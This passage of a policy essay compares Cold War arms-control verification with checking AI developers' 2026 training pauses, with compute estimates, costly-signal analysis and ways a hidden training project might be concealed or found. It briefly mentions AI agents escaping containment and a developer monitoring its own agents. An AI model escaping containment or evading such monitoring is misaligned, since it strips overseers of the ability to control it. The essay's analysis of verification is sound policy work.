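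Several layers of monitoring are valuable when they are independent. If, for illustration, a violation had an even chance of getting past each of six independent layers, its chance of getting past all six would be 1 in 64. But if one ministry decided which buildings the monitors could enter, a violation in a building left off the list might escape all six. The Soviet army used a similar gap when it moved tanks beyond the Urals before the CFE treaty's limits took effect. Inspectors inside the treaty zone could have done their work perfectly without finding those tanks.

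### How long would a large training run take?

In AI, the equivalent of an attacker's preparation time is the time a developer needs to train a much more capable model after deciding to do so.

In an invented example, a developer has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations (additions or multiplications) a second. During a long training run, the chips average 40 percent of that speed because they wait for data and for each other, and sometimes fail. Together they perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 4×10^19 operations a second. A training run of 5×10^26 operations takes 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. With half the chips, it takes about 290 days.

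A training run that takes 145 days would take 290 with half the chips. If a rival needs 60 days to discover that the run has begun, it has 85 days left to respond in the first case and 230 in the second. Because halving the chips more than doubles the time left to respond, a cut in chips is a useful concession even from a developer with bad intentions.

The result depends on what the developer is trying to do and how efficiently it works.

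| Case | Operations needed | Days with 100,000 chips | Days with 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5×10^26 | 145 | 290 |
| 60 percent use instead of 40 | 5×10^26 | 96 | 193 |
| Better algorithms halve the work | 2.5×10^26 | 72 | 145 |
| Reinforcement learning on an existing model, with a tenth of the work | 5×10^25 | 14 | 29 |

Better algorithms could cancel the concession completely. A developer that gives up half its chips and then learns to train an equally good model with half the operations is back at 145 days. Soviet planners had no comparable way to halve the number of tanks they needed within a year. Developers often discover or publish such improvements, so a limit on chips becomes less effective over time unless governments tighten it.

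The last row is the most worrying for anyone who wants warning. A developer that already has a strong model can improve it with reinforcement learning without starting over. In this example, the reinforcement learning run takes two weeks with all the chips or four with half of them, while the rival needs 60 days to notice anything. OpenAI's August hold applied to a run of this type. Rivals therefore have the least time to check a promise about the stage of training that developers may most want to continue.

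The example also leaves out the months of smaller experiments that usually come before a large run, which would give outsiders more time if they could see them. It ignores newer chips and the possibility that a developer splits a run across several sites or steals a model instead of training one. Most of these omissions make 145 days too long, so a cautious planner should treat the figure as the US agencies treated their 40 to 50 days, as a guide to what a cut changes and not as a guarantee of warning.

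*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) deals with the problem by setting very low limits. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organization that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic if it comes soon. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Governments would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which can each do roughly 10^15 operations a second.

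The example shows why the draft needs both limits. The developer's 100,000 chips would pass 10^24 operations in about seven hours, much too fast for anyone to detect from outside. Sixteen chips running at the same efficiency would need about five years. Governments can therefore enforce the training limit only if they know where nearly all the large groups of chips are and what they are running. The draft would also restrict research that might make its limits obsolete, and that restriction would be much harder to check. The draft acknowledges that new training methods could weaken the agreement and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

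### What would a racing developer refuse to give up?

The assault crossing units were better evidence of Soviet plans than total troop numbers. Anyone judging a rival's restraint in AI can look for the same kind of asset, one that a developer needs to get ahead but not to be careful.

| Step | Would a developer set on racing take it anyway? | Could outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better protection against theft of its models | Yes, since theft helps its rivals | Barely |
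| A short pause to repair containment | Probably, since escaped agents cause it trouble too | Mainly through its own account |
| An audit whose scope it chooses | Probably | The auditor's name, perhaps a report |
| Moving many researchers to safety work | Not many of them | Partly, through staff |
| Keeping a new model out of its own research for months | No | Only from inside |
| Selling chips or canceling orders | No, unless it was short of money | Partly, through suppliers |
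| Letting inspectors see what its chips are running | No | Yes |

Most of what companies announced in 2026 belongs in the upper half of this table. These steps may have been entirely sincere, but they are weak evidence of sincerity. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that even a reckless company would have had to deal with, if only to protect itself from investigations and lawsuits. Anthropic wanted time to guard its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which a company that cared only about winning would also have wanted to guard.

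Anthropic's other measures are closer to the lower half. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety, monitoring and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic had also said that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research to make later models more capable. This resembles the promise on crossing units because it restricts something a racing developer would badly want to keep. But 14 days is short, safety work is exempt, and, as the Tech Trenches blog points out, Anthropic decides which work counts as safety.

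The Soviet army similarly changed which category some of its forces fell under when it transferred three divisions to the navy. An AI developer could do this just by relabeling a research project, and an outsider who saw only the totals would not know.

The theory of costly signals, which Western scholars applied to Gorbachev, has also been applied to AI. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes several kinds of costly signal. A sender can tie its hands with a public commitment, give up something at the start that it cannot recover, or take on a burden that will continue. One of the report's examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar product.

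By this standard, OpenAI's monitoring may be a better signal than its pauses. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing used for the work it monitors. OpenAI bears this cost for as long as the monitoring runs, while the cost of a pause stops growing when training resumes. But the monitoring also protects OpenAI from its own agents, so a company acting only in its own interest might do the same.

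The size of a concession is easier to judge against the lead it puts at risk. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay is between about an eighth and a quarter of such a lead over China, similar to the tenth of his troops and fifth of his tanks that Gorbachev offered to cut. But Amodei acknowledged in his notes that smaller-scale research had continued and would recover part of the delay. Similarly, Soviet infantry that stayed behind in East Germany had made up for some of the missing tanks.

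OpenAI's leaders made a different proposal on the day Amodei's essay appeared, suggesting flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such a limit would need an agreed measure of intelligence, which nobody has. NATO could not agree on the simpler question of how to weigh a tank against an aircraft.

### Motive and ability

A company that announces a pause may care about safety, need time for repairs, want to please investors or customers, or hope that a law will slow its rivals. Several of these motives can apply at once, as they did for Gorbachev. Anthropic published its essay 11 days after its shares began trading. The essay called for legislation that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. The shares rose about 7 percent that morning. The Tech Trenches blogger says he cannot tell how much of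 the rise the essay caused, because index funds had to buy the stock the same day.

NATO's analysts never settled what Gorbachev's motives were, and a rival AI developer that waited to learn why a company had paused might also wait for years. The rival could instead estimate how capable a model the company could finish within six months if it changed its mind. Six weeks without pretraining would hardly change that estimate, but giving up half the company's chips would lower it considerably, whatever the company's reasons.

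Commentators disagree about whether a pause could persuade China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants American companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to Beijing, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the companies resume as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

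The Soviet case gives Lifland some support, since Gorbachev got his treaty within two years of announcing unilateral cuts. But NATO's analysts could see the tanks leave, and a forum for treaty talks already existed. Chinese officials could not see an American company stop training, and if they trusted only what they could check, they would learn little from a pause. Lifland's plan would therefore work better if the companies first let outsiders, perhaps including Chinese ones, confirm that the chips had stopped running. His critics can fairly reply that the United States would take the risk of a pause before it knew whether China would reciprocate.

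### How quickly could a developer reverse it?

The House Armed Services Committee's rule, to take no step harder to reverse than the rival's steps, transfers well to AI. Using it requires an estimate of how long each step would take to reverse.

A developer can end a pause within hours. It can move chips from serving customers back to training within days, though it may lose customers. Moving researchers back might take weeks, and replacing chips it had sold would probably take months. A factory that makes advanced chips takes years to build. These are rough guesses, but the differences are large enough to suggest matching a rival's pause with a pause and selling chips only if the rival sells its own.

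A company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so it should not publish them in return for a promise that a rival could drop overnight.

Measured this way, the restraint declared in 2026 looks more like the withdrawn Su-24 bombers, which could return quickly, than like the tank regiments. Pausing a training run is even easier to reverse because the chips stay in place.

### Where the comparison breaks down

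A developer can copy a model's weights to another country in hours, far faster than the Soviet Union could move a tank division to Siberia. Whoever receives the weights needs far fewer chips to run the model than its maker needed to train it. Counting and destroying chips therefore limits future models much better than existing ones. The governments that signed the CFE treaty could know roughly how many tanks were left in Europe, but no count of chips would show how many copies of a dangerous model remained.

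AI research is also easier to hide than military forces. Soviet staffs could practice an offensive without moving a tank, but they had to move tanks to carry one out. An AI researcher can test a new training method on a few hundred chips, among thousands doing ordinary work, and the result may be a page of notes. The Soviet biological weapons program is a closer comparison than the army, because its institutes also did legitimate work with the same equipment.

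The pace is different too. The US agencies could count the Soviet withdrawals, count again four months later and correct their mistakes, but OpenAI's September pause lasted only 11 days. An intelligence service working at the old speed would have judged the pause only after it ended, but a rival needed the judgment while it was on.

In the Soviet case, governments made the promises and no court had authority over them. Several of the AI promises made in 2026 came from companies. A company's shareholders, employees and regulators may learn the truth and punish a lie, as the warning in Anthropic's prospectus illustrates. A legislature can also make the company's promise a legal duty, as Amodei wants Congress to do. But another company may overtake it, and its own government could order it to change course.

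This matters most between countries. Chinese officials could believe Anthropic completely and still expect OpenAI, or the Defense Department, to continue. An American company's pause is weak evidence of American policy unless the government backs it, and the White House accord does not commit the government to any limit. American officials would have the same problem with a Chinese company's promise, since Beijing could overrule the company.

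According to UA.News, one of Amodei's proposals is to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check how well a company follows its security rules. Western military missions in East Germany successfully did a similar job during the Cold War, though from outside the bases. An evaluator who saw the training schedules every day could confirm a pause on the day it began. Evaluators would need to be free to publish their findings, and the company would need to be prevented from choosing only friendly evaluators.

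### Would anyone notice a hidden project?

Size is the main reason to expect that a secret project would be discovered. A project with 100,000 chips would need as much electricity as a small city, a very large building, and suppliers of chips, transformers and cooling equipment who kept records. Foreign intelligence services could watch for all of these. Building the site would also take longer than the 145 days of training, so they would have a good chance of finding it before the model was finished. A smaller site would be easier to hide, but with 10,000 chips the training run in the example would take almost four years.

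The people working on a secret project could also reveal it. To catch up with the best developers, the project would need skilled researchers and engineers, who would stop publishing, change jobs or talk to friends. Vladimir Pasechnik knew enough about Biopreparat to expose it when he defected. Baker and colleagues rely on people for half of their verification layers, partly because someone who works on a violation can report it even when every device has failed.

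The same program also supports the opposing argument, because many people knew about it for well over a decade and hardly any told the West. A state that punishes whistleblowers severely and controls its researchers' travel could probably keep some AI work secret too, at least for the few months that a project might need.

A developer might also not need a new building. A company with a million chips in ordinary service could divert a tenth of them to get the 100,000 in the example, without changing its substations or power bill. Satellite photographs taken before and after would look alike. Reinforcement learning on an existing model would take less computing, perhaps two weeks on those chips, and a state that had stolen a strong model could skip the long training run.

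A large new site is likely to be discovered, but a diversion inside existing data centers will probably go unnoticed unless inspectors can see what the chips are running. If American officials looked hard for a new Chinese site of 100,000 chips and found none, they would have good reason to think there wasn't one, but they would have learned almost nothing about what China's existing data centers were doing.
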